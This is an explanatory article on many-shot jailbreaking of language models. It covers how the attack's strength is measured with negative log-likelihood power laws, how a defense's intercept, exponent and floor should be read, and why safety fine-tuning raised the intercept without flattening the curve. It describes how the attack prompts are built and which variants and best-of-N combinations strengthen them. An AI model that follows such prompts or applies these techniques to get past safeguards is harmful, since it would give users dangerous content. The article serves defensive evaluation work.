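# Intercept versus exponent: how to judge defenses against many-shot jailbreaking

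## Many-shot jailbreaking and how its strength is measured

Many-shot jailbreaking (MSJ) is an attack on large language models. The attacker writes one very long prompt, made up mostly of invented dialogues in which an AI assistant answers harmful requests, and ends it with a real harmful request. A model with ordinary safety training will normally still refuse after a few such dialogues, but many models have continued the pattern and answered after dozens or hundreds.

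Anil, Durmus and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, described the attack in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* in April 2024. A revised version appeared at the machine learning conference NeurIPS later that year. Other researchers had already tried prompts with a few invented dialogues. Anil and colleagues used many more, and found that the attack grows stronger with the number of dialogues, along a curve regular enough to extrapolate. Defenders can therefore check how a defense changes the curve, which is a harder test than whether it stops the particular prompts they tried.

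### Long prompts and learning from examples

A model's context window is the amount of text it can take in at once, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words). At the start of 2023, a typical window held about 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay, according to Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), the announcement that accompanied the paper. A year later, some models could take a million or more. That size is now ordinary. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a one-million-token window for every current Claude model, including the cheapest. Anthropic equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages, so an attacker can now fill roughly 2,500 pages.

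Models learn in training to refuse the requests that this attack gets them to answer. A developer first trains a model to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, then trains it to act as a helpful assistant that declines dangerous requests. This second stage mostly uses two methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a person or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Both methods change the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine its behavior, so their effects carry over to every later conversation.

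In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task or pattern from examples in the prompt, without any change to its weights. For example, given a list of English words with their French translations, a capable model will translate the next English word without being told to. Each example is called a "shot", which gives many-shot jailbreaking (MSJ) its name. In MSJ, each shot is an invented exchange in which a harmful question gets a compliant answer.

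The layout of the prompt probably matters too. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, explain that chat models learn to treat text differently depending on whether special markers attribute it to the user or the assistant. In training, text marked as the assistant's usually shows good behavior. An MSJ prompt contains many turns in which the "assistant" behaves badly, and the model continues in that character. The basic form of the attack requires direct programming access to a model, because consumer chat applications do not let users insert fake assistant turns.

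Anil and colleagues had a model without safety training generate the demonstrations, then shuffled them and laid them out as a conversation. The demonstrations did not have to cover the subject of the final request. In one test, the researchers asked questions about deception after demonstrations from a broad mix of other harmful topics, and the attack worked about as well as with demonstrations of deception. Demonstrations of discrimination alone did not work. For questions on most other topics, the mixed prompts were somewhat less effective, though they still improved with length. So the model seems to pick up a general habit of complying, and not just facts that the attacker has already put in the prompt.

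### What the first experiments found

In their headline result, Anil and colleagues reported that the attack on Claude 2.0, a model from 2023, did not work at all with 5 shots and worked consistently with 256. Their detailed figures show a less clear pattern. The table gives the percentage of prompts that drew a harmful response from the model, rounded to one decimal place, for four kinds of dangerous request.

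| Shots | Violent or hateful | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 16 | 0 | 5.9 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| 32 | 3.9 | 18.4 | 8.2 | 11.7 |
| 64 | 13.7 | 36.7 | 33.2 | 31.3 |
| 128 | 28.9 | 51.2 | 64.5 | 39.8 |
| 205 | 39.1 | 72.7 | 67.6 | 57.4 |

Most attempts in the first column still failed at 205 shots, so "consistently" overstates that result. But success rates had not levelled off in any of the four columns by then, when prompts were nearly 70,000 tokens long. Insults took far fewer shots to elicit. When the demonstrations showed an assistant abusing users who had asked innocent questions, Claude 2.0 did the same more than half the time after about 8 shots, and more than 90% of the time after 256.

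In a second set of experiments, Anil and colleagues used questionnaires. The model reads a statement typical of a malign personality trait, such as psychopathy, and answers yes or no to whether it agrees. They tested Claude 2.0, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Meta's Llama 2 (70B), and Mistral 7B. With around 128 shots, all five models gave the psychopathic answer almost every time. These answers are less harmful than usable dangerous instructions, since nobody can do much with a "yes". But the experiments are still useful because they show the same weakness in models from four developers, and one-word answers are very easy to measure.

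Part of the team also ran the attack separately, with its own code, on HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests. With 128 shots, the attack succeeded on 31% of the requests against Claude 2.0. The best other attack that HarmBench's creators had tried on that model succeeded on 2%.

These figures are all for models released in 2023. Before publishing, Anthropic briefed other developers and added some protections to its own systems, so the figures describe the problem as researchers first measured it and are not estimates for current products.

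### Two ways to measure the attack

The percentages above are attack success rates, meaning the share of responses to attack prompts that a judge marks as harmful. The judge is usually another language model. For the dangerous requests, Anil and colleagues used Claude 2.0 itself, prompted with about a dozen hand-labelled examples, and its labels matched human labels on roughly 98% of 2,000 test responses.

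The success rate is the number that people outside the field care about, but it is hard to measure when it is low. Every figure in the table is a multiple of 1/256 before rounding, so 0.4% means one success in 256 attempts, and a much lower rate will usually show up as zero. If a model's chance of complying rises from one in a million to one in ten thousand, the model has become a hundred times more vulnerable, but a test of this size would almost certainly miss the change.

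The second measure avoids this by looking at probabilities directly. A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of its prompt, so a tester can pick a particular harmful answer and read off how likely the model was to give it. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is minus the logarithm of that probability:

NLL = −ln P(harmful answer | *n* shots, final question)

Here *n* is the number of shots and ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose a model gives the psychopathic answer on a questionnaire a probability of 1%. The natural logarithm of 0.01 is −4.61, so the NLL is 4.61. If more shots raise the probability to 10%, the NLL falls to 2.30. At 50% it is 0.69, and at 100% it would be zero. Each tenfold rise in probability lowers the NLL by 2.30, whether from one in a million to one in a hundred thousand or from 1% to 10%.

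Unlike attack success rate, the NLL of a harmful answer is safer when it is higher, because a higher NLL means the model is less likely to give that answer.

Anil and colleagues averaged the NLL over many different questions and many draws of demonstrations. This takes little compute because a model reads its prompt from left to right, so one pass over a prompt with 100 exchanges gives the NLL of all 100 answers, each conditioned on the exchanges before it. Between 1 and 4 shots, the success rates in the table, which come from sampling, hardly change, while the NLL for the same four kinds of request is already falling.

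One drawback of NLL is that it measures the probability of one exact answer, although a model can comply in many other wordings. The probability of an answer several paragraphs long is also tiny, because it is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens. Anil and colleagues summed the NLL over the whole answer and got values in the hundreds for dangerous requests, even at shot counts where Claude 2.0 complied with a fair share of them. Changes in such a curve are therefore still informative about the chance of harm, but its height is not. Ackerman and Panickssery, who call NLL a proxy for success, averaged over tokens instead, so their values are far smaller and readers can't compare them with the earlier ones.

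Outsiders testing a commercial model can often measure only the success rate, because they can't get the probabilities that the method requires. Anil and colleagues had to leave out Google DeepMind's models because Google did not provide these probabilities.

### The shape of the curve

Anil and colleagues found that NLL follows a power law in the number of shots on every task they tried. In a power law, multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor. In a hypothetical example, the NLL of a harmful one-word answer is 8 with one shot and halves every time the number of shots quadruples.

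| Shots | NLL | Probability of the harmful answer | Expected successes in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.03% | 0.1 |
| 4 | 4 | 1.8% | 5 |
| 16 | 2 | 13.5% | 35 |
| 64 | 1 | 36.8% | 94 |
| 256 | 0.5 | 60.7% | 155 |

On ordinary axes, the NLL column forms a curve that falls steeply and then flattens. On logarithmic axes, equal distances represent equal ratios, so each quadrupling of the shot count is one step right, each halving of the NLL is one step down, and the points lie on a straight line. This is useful because a tester can fit the line at shot counts where the attack still almost never works, then extend it to estimate how long a prompt would have to be for the attack to work.

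The success column gives much less warning. It stays near zero and then climbs quickly, even though the underlying process is the same from the first row to the last, so someone watching only success rates could easily mistake the early stretch for safety. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, saw this pattern in a real model when they repeated the personality experiments on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. Within 128 shots, the probability of the malign answer rose slowly at first, steeply around the 50% mark, and then levelled off.

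The straight line is an approximation. The five models in the questionnaire experiment followed it only after enough shots, and Anil and colleagues found some evidence that a curve that levels off at both ends fits better, particularly when shots are few. Still, the general pattern has held up outside Anthropic, where Ackerman and Panickssery found a power law in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

Harmless tasks follow the same kind of curve. Anil and colleagues gave the model correct worked examples from six standard datasets unrelated to safety, including trivia questions and tests of logic and common sense. The NLL of the right answer again fell as a power law. Anthropic therefore describes MSJ as a special case of in-context learning. Larger models, which tend to learn better from examples, also tended to need fewer shots before the attack worked, which suggests a connection.

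Anil and colleagues claimed only "some evidence" for a common mechanism, and two curves of the same shape do not prove one. If they are right, the ability that lets a model learn a translation format from a page of examples would also let it learn to misbehave, so a developer who weakened that ability would take away something users rely on.

Developers want to stop the harmful curve from falling without changing the harmless ones. A defense can push the harmful curve up, so that the model starts out safer and an attacker needs a longer prompt to get the same result. It can also flatten the curve, so that each extra demonstration helps the attacker less. An evaluation should establish which of these a defense does, because the difference matters a great deal with context windows of a million tokens. A success rate at a single prompt length cannot reveal it.

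## What the intercept, the exponent and the floor say about a defense

Anil and colleagues described the curve with a formula that has three fitted numbers, C, α and K:

NLL(n) = C·n^(−α) + K

In the formula NLL(n) = C·n^(−α) + K, NLL(n) is the average NLL of the harmful answers after n shots. K is the floor that the NLL approaches as the attacker adds shots without limit. C is the height of the curve above the floor at one shot, where the NLL is C + K. The exponent α determines how fast that height shrinks as the attacker adds shots. At α = 0.5, quadrupling the shots halves it. At α = 0.25, halving it takes sixteen times as many shots, and at α = 0 extra shots change nothing.

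If K is zero, taking logarithms of both sides gives ln NLL = ln C − α·ln n. On logarithmic axes this is a straight line with intercept ln C and slope −α. If K is positive, the line levels off toward K. So a defense can raise C, lower α or raise K.

### How many shots the attacker needs

Suppose the attack works once the NLL falls to a threshold τ. Setting NLL(n) equal to τ gives C·n^(−α) = τ − K. Rearranging gives n^α = C/(τ − K), and therefore:

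shots needed = (C / (τ − K))^(1/α)

If τ is at or below K, no number of shots is enough, because the curve always stays above K.

The table applies the formula to four hypothetical cases. The threshold is τ = 1, which for a one-word answer means a probability of 37%.

| Defense | C | α | K | NLL at 1 shot | NLL at 64 shots | Shots needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 0.5 | 0 | 8 | 1 | 64 |
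| Higher start | 16 | 0.5 | 0 | 16 | 2 | 256 |
| Flatter curve | 8 | 0.25 | 0 | 8 | 2.83 | 4,096 |
| Higher floor | 8 | 0.5 | 1 | 9 | 2 | No number is enough |

In the longest prompts that Anil and colleagues used for dangerous requests, shots averaged about 340 tokens. At that rate, the 256 shots needed after doubling C would take about 87,000 tokens, well inside a million-token window. The 4,096 shots needed after halving the exponent would take about 1.4 million, too many to fit. A test at 64 shots alone would make the higher start and the higher floor look equally effective, because both give the same NLL there and so the same 13.5% chance of the harmful answer. At 1,024 shots, the chance is 61% with the higher start and 29% with the higher floor.

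The ranking also depends on τ, which varies with the attacker. Someone who can send a prompt a thousand times has a good chance of success even if each try works only 0.1% of the time, which corresponds to τ = 6.9. At that threshold, two shots are enough in every row of the table except the one with doubled C, where the attacker needs six.

Attackers can realistically make repeated attempts. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, sent models up to 10,000 randomly altered versions of each harmful request and got Claude 3.5 Sonnet to give harmful answers to 78% of the requests. Adding many-shot demonstrations cut the number of attempts needed for a 74% success rate from 6,000 to 274.

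A floor (K) of 1 is far too low, because the probability of a one-word harmful answer can still approach 37% as the prompt gets longer. Keeping that probability below one in a million at any prompt length would require a K of at least 13.8.

Ackerman and Panickssery compared success rates with NLL values on one set of harmful requests, and judged that jailbreaks begin once the NLL per token drops to about 1.0. They then extended the fitted line for a model they had trained against the attack, and projected that it would reach this value at about 256 shots. A prompt that long would take about 32,000 tokens, four times the model's context window. But the projection is to about five times as many shots as in their longest test prompts, which had 48. They acknowledge that the curve could start to fall faster beyond 48 shots, although Anil and colleagues saw no such change in larger models at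 hundreds of shots.

### How much delay a higher start can buy

When K is zero, multiplying C by a factor r multiplies the number of shots needed by r^(1/α), so the same change in C has a larger effect when the exponent α is smaller.

| Exponent α | Shots needed if C rises by 10% | Shots needed if C doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2 times as many | 4 times as many |
| 0.25 | 1.5 times as many | 16 times as many |
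| 0.05 | 6.7 times as many | About a million times as many |

Measured curves for long answers are close to the bottom row. In the supervised fine-tuning runs of Anil and colleagues, the NLL of insulting replies stayed between roughly 100 and 120 as the number of shots rose from 2 to 32, so the exponent can't have been much above 0.07.

The bottom row is less surprising in terms of probability. Raising an NLL of 110 by 10% makes that exact answer about 60,000 times less likely, which is a large change in the model's behavior even if it looks small on the graph. Still, the delay is real, and Anil and colleagues say that the number of shots needed grows exponentially with the intercept, which might be enough for products with a limited context window.

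Attackers can use the same arithmetic in reverse. At α = 0.05, lowering C by 10% cuts the shots needed to about an eighth. When Anil and colleagues added a second, unrelated jailbreak to every exchange in the prompt, harmful answers became more likely at every length they tried. They also translated the dialogues, swapped the user and assistant labels, or replaced the labels. These changes moved the intercept substantially but left the slope about the same, and they seemed to help the attacker, perhaps because the altered prompts looked less like the model's safety training.

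Anil and colleagues therefore judge a defense by whether it lowers the exponent or raises the floor. They think a defense that only raises the intercept just means the attack needs more demonstrations to work. Ideally the exponent would fall close to zero, so that harmful demonstrations would have no effect however many the prompt contained. Developers could also shorten the context window, but that would make the model less useful.

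This is a good test, but it is slightly misleading to say that "only delays" separates the two kinds of change, because when K is zero, a lower exponent also only delays the attack unless the exponent reaches exactly zero. Halving the exponent squares the number of shots needed, so 64 becomes 4,096 and 4,096 becomes about 17 million. At α = 0.05, raising C by 23% would also turn 64 shots into 4,096.

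The better argument for changing the exponent is that the protection lasts longer as context windows and models grow. Context windows have grown about 250-fold since the start of 2023. To offset that growth through C alone, a defense would have to raise C by about 32% at α = 0.05, but about sixteenfold at α = 0.5. The exponent may also rise over time, since Anil and colleagues found larger exponents in larger models from the same family. A margin that looks comfortable on a small model could then shrink on its successor.

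### One harmful answer among many

The fitted floor can be misleading because NLL measures the probability of only one exact wording. Suppose a model always complies with a request but is equally likely to use any of a million wordings. The NLL of each wording is then 13.8, no matter how many shots the prompt contains. This would look like a high floor, although the model never refuses.

A change of style can therefore look like a safety gain. Suppose training changed how the model phrases its harmful answers, so that it used the tested wording half as often at every prompt length. The NLL at each length would rise by 0.69, and so would the fitted K, but the model would be just as likely to give a harmful answer.

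Similarly, Anil and colleagues found that the NLL of harmless answers rose during reinforcement learning on many-shot prompts. They thought this was probably because the model's style had drifted away from that of the reference answers. They also checked whether reinforcement learning had raised the intercept for insults merely by making the model's word choice more predictable, and concluded that this could explain only a small part of the increase.

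Short answers largely avoid the problem. On a yes-or-no questionnaire there is hardly any other way to give the harmful answer, so a high floor there means the model is unlikely to give it. For longer answers, a tester also needs to let the model write its own responses and count how many are harmful.

### Why a higher floor can look like a lower exponent

Testers often fit a straight line on logarithmic axes and treat its slope as the exponent. This works only if K is zero. Differentiating ln NLL with respect to ln n, and dropping the minus sign, gives the slope at any one point on the curve:

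local slope = α·C·n^(−α) / NLL(n) = α·(1 − K/NLL(n))

The slope equals α when the NLL is far above the floor, and shrinks toward zero as the NLL approaches it. In the hypothetical case with the higher floor, α is 0.5, but the local slope is 0.44 at one shot, 0.33 at 16 shots and 0.25 at 64. A tester working near 64 shots would therefore find the same slope as for the flatter curve, where α is 0.25. The defense with the flatter curve fails at 4,096 shots, when the NLL falls to 1, while the higher floor keeps the NLL above 1 at any number of shots.

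The floor may explain some of the very shallow slopes for long answers. Suppose that 90 units of NLL come from the exact wording of an answer, which no number of demonstrations can make predictable. If the total NLL is 110 and α is 0.3, the local slope is about 0.05. A tester who ignored the floor would conclude that demonstrations barely influence the model, even though they are quickly reducing the other 20 units.

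A measured example comes from scaling-law research, which studies how a model's prediction error falls as developers add parameters, training data or computing power. Researchers often use the same formula there, with one of these quantities in place of the number of shots. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) fits it to six models of different sizes from the Pythia series. Leaving out the floor nearly halved the fitted exponent and made the fitting error almost ten times as large. The paper concludes that a graph of such a law on logarithmic axes should be curved.

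A parallel upward shift is also ambiguous. On logarithmic axes, it multiplies every NLL by the same factor. This increases only C if the floor, K, is zero, but increases both C and K if the floor is positive, in which case the defense has done part of what Anil and colleagues ask for. They checked for this and saw no significant shift in K during their training runs.

### What "intercept" means when there are no shots

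The intercept of the fitted line is its height at one shot. Anil and colleagues describe it as a measure of how likely the harmful answer is with no demonstrations. Strictly, the power law has no value at zero shots, because n^(−α) grows without limit as n approaches zero, and a logarithmic axis has no zero.

In an appendix, they give a version that repairs this, the bounded power law:

NLL(n) = C·(1 + n/n_c)^(−α) + K

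With no shots, the NLL is now C + K. The new number, n_c, sets the scale at which demonstrations start to matter. Far below n_c the curve is almost flat, and far above it the curve behaves like an ordinary power law with C·n_c^α in place of C. Solving for the threshold as before gives:

shots needed = n_c·((C / (τ − K))^(1/α) − 1)

A defense can therefore increase the number of shots an attack needs without making the model any safer against a request with no shots. Suppose C = 8, α = 0.5, K = 0 and τ = 1. The attacker needs 252 shots if n_c is 4 and 2,520 if n_c is 40, but the NLL with no shots is 8 in both cases. Someone who fitted a straight line at high shot counts would report a higher intercept for n_c = 40, and might wrongly infer that the model had become less likely to comply with a bare request.

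A larger n_c can also look like a lower exponent. The bounded law multiplies the local slope by n/(n + n_c), so with n_c at 40 and K at zero, the slope at 10 shots is only a fifth of α. A defense that raises n_c will therefore flatten the curve in a short test, but the curve will steepen again in longer prompts. To rule this out, a tester has to go well past the shot count where the flat stretch could end.

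The bounded law fitted the questionnaire results well for several sizes of an older Anthropic model, even with few shots. Anil and colleagues concede that it may fit better simply because it has one more fitted parameter. Extra parameters can also make predictions worse. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) compared the two laws on small models trained on artificial data. When fitted to all the points, both laws had an error of about 2.7% of the average probability. When fitted to only the first 5% of the points and used to predict the rest, the plain law had an error of 6.2% and the bounded law 11.4%. A third law, which treats in-context learning as Bayesian updating, had the lowest error, at 4.9%. So the bounded law is more sensible near zero, but it is risky to use for forecasting from short prompts.

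### Why short prompts may not settle the question

Even if the plain power law is exactly right, a narrow range of shot counts may not be enough to determine its parameters. The table compares two hypothetical curves, one without a floor (C = 8, α = 0.25) and one with a floor (C = 7.3, α = 0.35, K = 1.2).

| Shots | NLL without a floor | NLL with a floor |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.66 | 5.69 |
| 8 | 4.76 | 4.73 |
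| 16 | 4.00 | 3.97 |
| 32 | 3.36 | 3.37 |
| 64 | 2.83 | 2.90 |
| 4,096 | 1.00 | 1.60 |

From 4 to 32 shots, the curves differ by less than 1%, which measurement noise could easily hide. But the curve without a floor reaches an NLL of 1 at 4,096 shots, while the curve with a floor never reaches it. Their exponents also differ, so a tester who measured one model before training and another after it might report a change in exponent that comes entirely from the fit.

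Scaling-law researchers have run into the same difficulty. *Skaling* (2026) reports that data from the middle of the range provide little information about the floor, and that the other fitted numbers shift to compensate for a wrong floor value. According to *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026), the floor is the hardest number to estimate because doing so requires measurements near it, which are the most expensive to collect. For many-shot jailbreaking, these would come from very long prompts.

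Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, measured how large the resulting forecasting errors can be. On artificial data, they found two sets of parameters whose fitting error was within 1% of the best possible. At 300 times the range of the data, the two fits gave estimates of the computing power needed to reach a particular prediction error that differed by a factor of 74.6. On four real datasets, fits at least as good as the one from a standard method gave estimates that differed by factors of 14 to 146, partly because the standard method had not found the best fit. Computing power plays the same role in their formula as the number of shots does in this one, so a forecast of the shots needed can probably be just as far off.

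The choice of formula also affects which parameter appears to change. Under the plain power law, Anil and colleagues found that larger models have larger exponents. They also accurately fitted data from two question-answering datasets with a law in which all model sizes share one exponent and only the floor depends on size. The models and tasks were different, so the results do not contradict each other. But any claim that a defense "changed the exponent" depends on the formula used, and is more convincing if it also holds under another.

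### A warning from repeated-sampling attacks

A good fit can be misleading because a curve can resemble a power law for a long stretch before departing from it, as happens in attacks that repeat the same request many times. The horizontal axis for those attacks counts separate attempts, so a failed forecast there does not mean that a forecast for many-shot jailbreaking will also fail.

Hughes and colleagues fitted a power law to the negative logarithm of the attack success rate. Using only the first 1,000 attempts per request, they predicted the success rate of text attacks after 10,000 attempts with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. The forecasts were good overall, but consistently too low for the models with the highest final success rates.

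*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains where the power law comes from. For any single request, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially, which is much faster than a power law. The average over requests follows a power law only if enough of them are extremely hard to jailbreak. The exponent therefore depends on the mix of requests in the test. Meta's Llama 3 8B showed no power law because the attack succeeded on every request within the available attempts.

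Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, tracked how the local exponent changes in open models as the number of attempts grows. It rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 at a few hundred, with no sign of settling. For two of these models, Biroli fitted a power law to the first 100 attempts and used it to predict the share of requests still unbroken after up to 10,000. The predictions were off by a factor of 1.4 to 20, depending on the model and the automated judge used to label the answers. Other researchers had reported that the curve eventually becomes exponential. Biroli attributes this to the limited number of test requests, since the hardest one determines the curve once the others have been broken.

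Averages could cause similar trouble for many-shot curves, because Anil and colleagues average the NLL over many questions. If those questions have different exponents, the average does not follow an exact power law. It becomes flatter as the prompt grows, because the questions whose NLL falls most slowly make up a growing share of the total. The average can also hide successful attacks. If the model is certain to give the harmful answer to half the questions (an NLL of 0) and the other half have an NLL of 10, the average is 5, which for a single question would mean a probability of 0.7%. Testers should therefore look at each question's curve as well as the average.

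People have nonetheless applied the exponent test to repeated sampling. In a LessWrong discussion, *best of n jailbreaking*, a commenter who had visited the many-shot jailbreaking poster at NeurIPS asked whether any defense changes the exponent of a repeated-sampling attack. A reply pointed to circuit breaking, which trains a model to disrupt its own internal processing when it starts to produce harmful text, because the slope with circuit breaking differed a little from Llama 3's. But Llama 3 8B is the model for which Schaeffer and colleagues found no power law, so it has no fixed exponent for a defense to change.

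## Fine-tuning experiments in which the exponent did not move

Developers already use supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to make models refuse harmful requests, so the easiest response to many-shot jailbreaking (MSJ) would be to do more of both. Anil and colleagues tested this first by measuring the attack at several points during ordinary safety training, then by adding many-shot attacks with harmless answers to the training data. In every run the intercept rose, so an attacker would need more shots, but the exponent hardly changed.

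### Ordinary safety training

The first experiments used the usual fine-tuning data, conversations between a user and an assistant, with nothing designed to counter MSJ. During supervised fine-tuning, the researchers measured the NLL of insulting answers at five points, from 10% of the way through training to the end. During reinforcement learning, they measured it at five points, from 20% to 80% of the way through, and measured the NLL of answers to requests about deception at three points.

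The later curves were higher but fell about as fast as before. They would have been flatter if training had taught the model to disregard bad examples. Reinforcement learning seems to have moved the insult curve much further than supervised fine-tuning did. Across all measurement points and prompt lengths, the plotted values for insults run from roughly 100 to 120 for supervised fine-tuning and from roughly 100 to 160 for reinforcement learning. For deception they run from roughly 510 to 570, so training can't have raised that curve by much more than a tenth.

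Fine-tuning made the model less likely to give a harmful answer when the prompt contained few or no demonstrations, but adding demonstrations still made harmful answers more likely. Anil and colleagues concluded that scaling up this training alone would not stop the attack at every prompt length.

The caption to these graphs confusingly says that training "decreases" the intercept. The main text and the graphs show the intercept rising, and the caption itself says that the probability of a harmful answer without demonstrations went down, which means that its NLL went up.

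Part of the rise could come from reinforcement learning making the model's wording more predictable, which raises the NLL of almost any answer other than its most likely one. The effect resembles lowering the model's temperature. A model divides its score for each possible next token by the temperature before turning the scores into probabilities, so a lower temperature gives the top-scoring tokens more of the probability.

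Suppose a model assigns a probability of 10% to a harmful token and 90% to a harmless one. Halving the temperature squares the odds of the harmful token, from 1 to 9 to 1 to 81. Its probability falls to 1.2% and its NLL rises from 2.30 to 4.41, although the model still ranks the two tokens in the same order.

A tester can undo this effect by raising the temperature. Anil and colleagues therefore recalculated the insult curve for Claude 2.0 at six temperatures between 0.7 and 1.9. If more predictable wording had caused the rise, one of the higher temperatures should have removed most of it. The best temperature, 1.3, lowered the curve only a little compared with the rise during reinforcement learning.

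This is decent evidence that most of the rise had some other cause. It doesn't show that the rise happened because the model became less likely to insult people, since the model might also have started phrasing its insults differently from the reference answers. Changing the temperature would not correct for that.

### Supervised fine-tuning on the attack itself

Ordinary training might have failed because its data contained too few examples of the attack. To test this, Anil and colleagues built a dataset of prompts with 1 to 10 demonstrations, each followed by a final question and a harmless answer. They varied whether the demonstrations had harmful questions, whether they had harmful answers, and whether the final question was harmful. The model had to learn to answer harmlessly in all eight combinations.

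In four of the combinations, the demonstrations show an assistant behaving badly. Some of these pair harmless questions with harmful answers, such as an insult in reply to a question about cooking. In the other four, the assistant behaves well. The researchers included these to keep the model able to use long prompts, since a model trained only on attacks might learn to refuse any prompt with many examples.

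The harmless answers came from datasets that Anthropic used to train models of human preferences. A model without safety training wrote the harmful ones. Training ran for about 1.07 billion tokens, and the researchers measured the curves at the start and after 134, 268, 536 and 1,073 million tokens. Their test prompts had 1 to 30 demonstrations, while the training prompts had at most 10. The table shows the four combinations they tested.

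| Questions in the demonstrations | Answers in the demonstrations | Final question | Answer whose NLL they measured | Slope after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Harmless | Harmless | Harmless | Close to zero |
| Harmful | Harmless | Harmful | Harmless | Close to zero |
| Harmless | Harmful | Harmless | Harmful | No lower than before |
| Harmful | Harmful | Harmful | Harmful | No lower than before |

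In both attacks, shown in the last two rows, training raised the intercept, but demonstrations still made harmful answers substantially more likely. When all the questions and answers were harmful, the plotted values ran from roughly 250 to 310, so a billion tokens of training raised the curve by about a quarter at most. The amount of training doubled between measurements without lowering the slope, so there is little reason to expect that more of the same data would have helped.

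Each extra demonstration apparently still helped the attacker, even at lengths where the model had seen many examples of the right response. The test prompts included the lengths used in training, and Anil and colleagues report no break in the curve at 10 shots. We would expect a break there if the model had learned to resist short attacks but not longer ones.

Part of the reason may be that short attacks rarely work. With 8 shots, the finished Claude 2.0 complied with dangerous requests about 1% of the time or less. It would therefore refuse almost all of the training prompts that contain such requests, so training would correct few mistakes and mostly teach the model how to word its refusals. This can't be the whole explanation, because about 8 shots were enough to make Claude 2.0 insult people more than half the time, and training did not lower the slope for harmful answers to harmless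 questions either.

### Reinforcement learning on the attack

Reinforcement learning seems a more direct way to train against MSJ, because whenever an attack works during training, the model's harmful answer gets a low score.

Anil and colleagues started from a version of Claude Instant, one of Anthropic's smaller models, that had not been through reinforcement learning. The NeurIPS version of the paper calls it a smaller Claude 2.0 model. They expected some attacks to succeed against it, which would give the training something to penalize. They kept the general training prompts but replaced those meant to teach harmlessness with many-shot prompts of up to 10 shots. They trained the model for 200 steps and measured the curves every 50 steps.

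The result was much the same as with supervised fine-tuning. The intercept for harmful answers rose, but the exponent did not fall, and adding shots still made harmful answers more likely at a predictable rate. The researchers also varied the share of many-shot prompts in the training mix and saw no qualitative difference, even when that share was half. The floor, K, did not shift significantly under either training method.

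### Why the curve for harmless answers went flat

The first two rows of the table show that fine-tuning can remove a slope. Before training, demonstrations of good behavior made a good answer more likely, as in other kinds of in-context learning, but after enough supervised fine-tuning the demonstrations had no effect.

Anil and colleagues explain that the model had by then learned the distribution of the harmless answers, meaning what such answers usually look like. Demonstrations help a model predict an answer by showing it what tone, length and content to expect. Once training has stored that information in the weights, the demonstrations no longer help. In a hypothetical case, the NLL of a harmless answer might fall from 300 with one shot to 260 with 16 shots before training, and be 240 with either number of shots afterward.

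So the exponent is not a fixed property of a model. But the harmless curve went flat because training had made the answers likely even without demonstrations. A developer can't use the same method as a defense, because it would mean training the model to give harmful answers without any demonstrations, which would produce a flat curve with a very low NLL. A defense has to produce a flat curve with a high NLL, so that a harmful answer stays unlikely even after hundreds of harmful demonstrations.

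The contrast also shows that the model could still learn from examples, since it responded to demonstrations of bad behavior even though it did not respond to demonstrations of good behavior. This makes sense if training had led the model to predict harmless answers everywhere. Another harmless demonstration would then add no information, while a harmful one would be strong evidence that this conversation was different.

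Reinforcement learning also brought the slope for harmless answers close to zero, but it raised their intercept, probably because the model's style drifted from the fixed reference answers. Anil and colleagues link this to the many general examples of helpful behavior included in training alongside the many-shot prompts.

The same drift could account for some of the rise in the harmful curve, since the harmful reference answers were fixed too. The safety gain from targeted reinforcement learning might then be smaller than it appears on the graph. The temperature test doesn't settle this, because it used insults after ordinary training and could detect only a change in how predictable the wording was.

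### What demonstrations do inside a model

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) offer a possible explanation of why demonstrations keep working on a model that has been trained to resist them. In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, they argue that harmful demonstrations act like a temporary round of harmful fine-tuning. The weights stay the same, but the model processes the final question roughly as if it had just been trained on the examples in the prompt.

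The experiments used two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Each model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads, were recorded at the end of a harmful question. For easier comparison, they were projected onto a two-dimensional map built from ordinary harmful and harmless prompts. When one harmful demonstration preceded the question, its activations fell among those of the harmful prompts, and the model refused. With 2, 4 and 8 demonstrations, they moved steadily toward the harmless prompts, and with 16 they were clearly among them.

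This fits what Anil and colleagues found. If safety training determines where the model starts and each demonstration moves it some distance away, more safety training could increase the distance it must move before the jailbreak works without reducing the effect of each demonstration. The attacker would need more shots, and the exponent could stay the same.

The evidence for this account is still fairly thin. Chen and colleagues argue mathematically that reading demonstrations is equivalent to training on them, but the equivalence is approximate and holds only when the implied training steps are small. Their formula for the shift in the activations also averages over the demonstrations instead of summing them. An average does not grow just because there are more examples, so the formula alone does not explain why 16 demonstrations move the model further than 8. The observed movement is more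 convincing than the derivation, but it is a change of position on a map and does not measure the exponent.

### Why the researchers doubted that delay would last

Anil and colleagues accepted that a higher intercept might be enough for models with a limited context window. But they doubted that the protection would last, mainly because attackers can lower the intercept again by combining many-shot jailbreaking with other jailbreaks.

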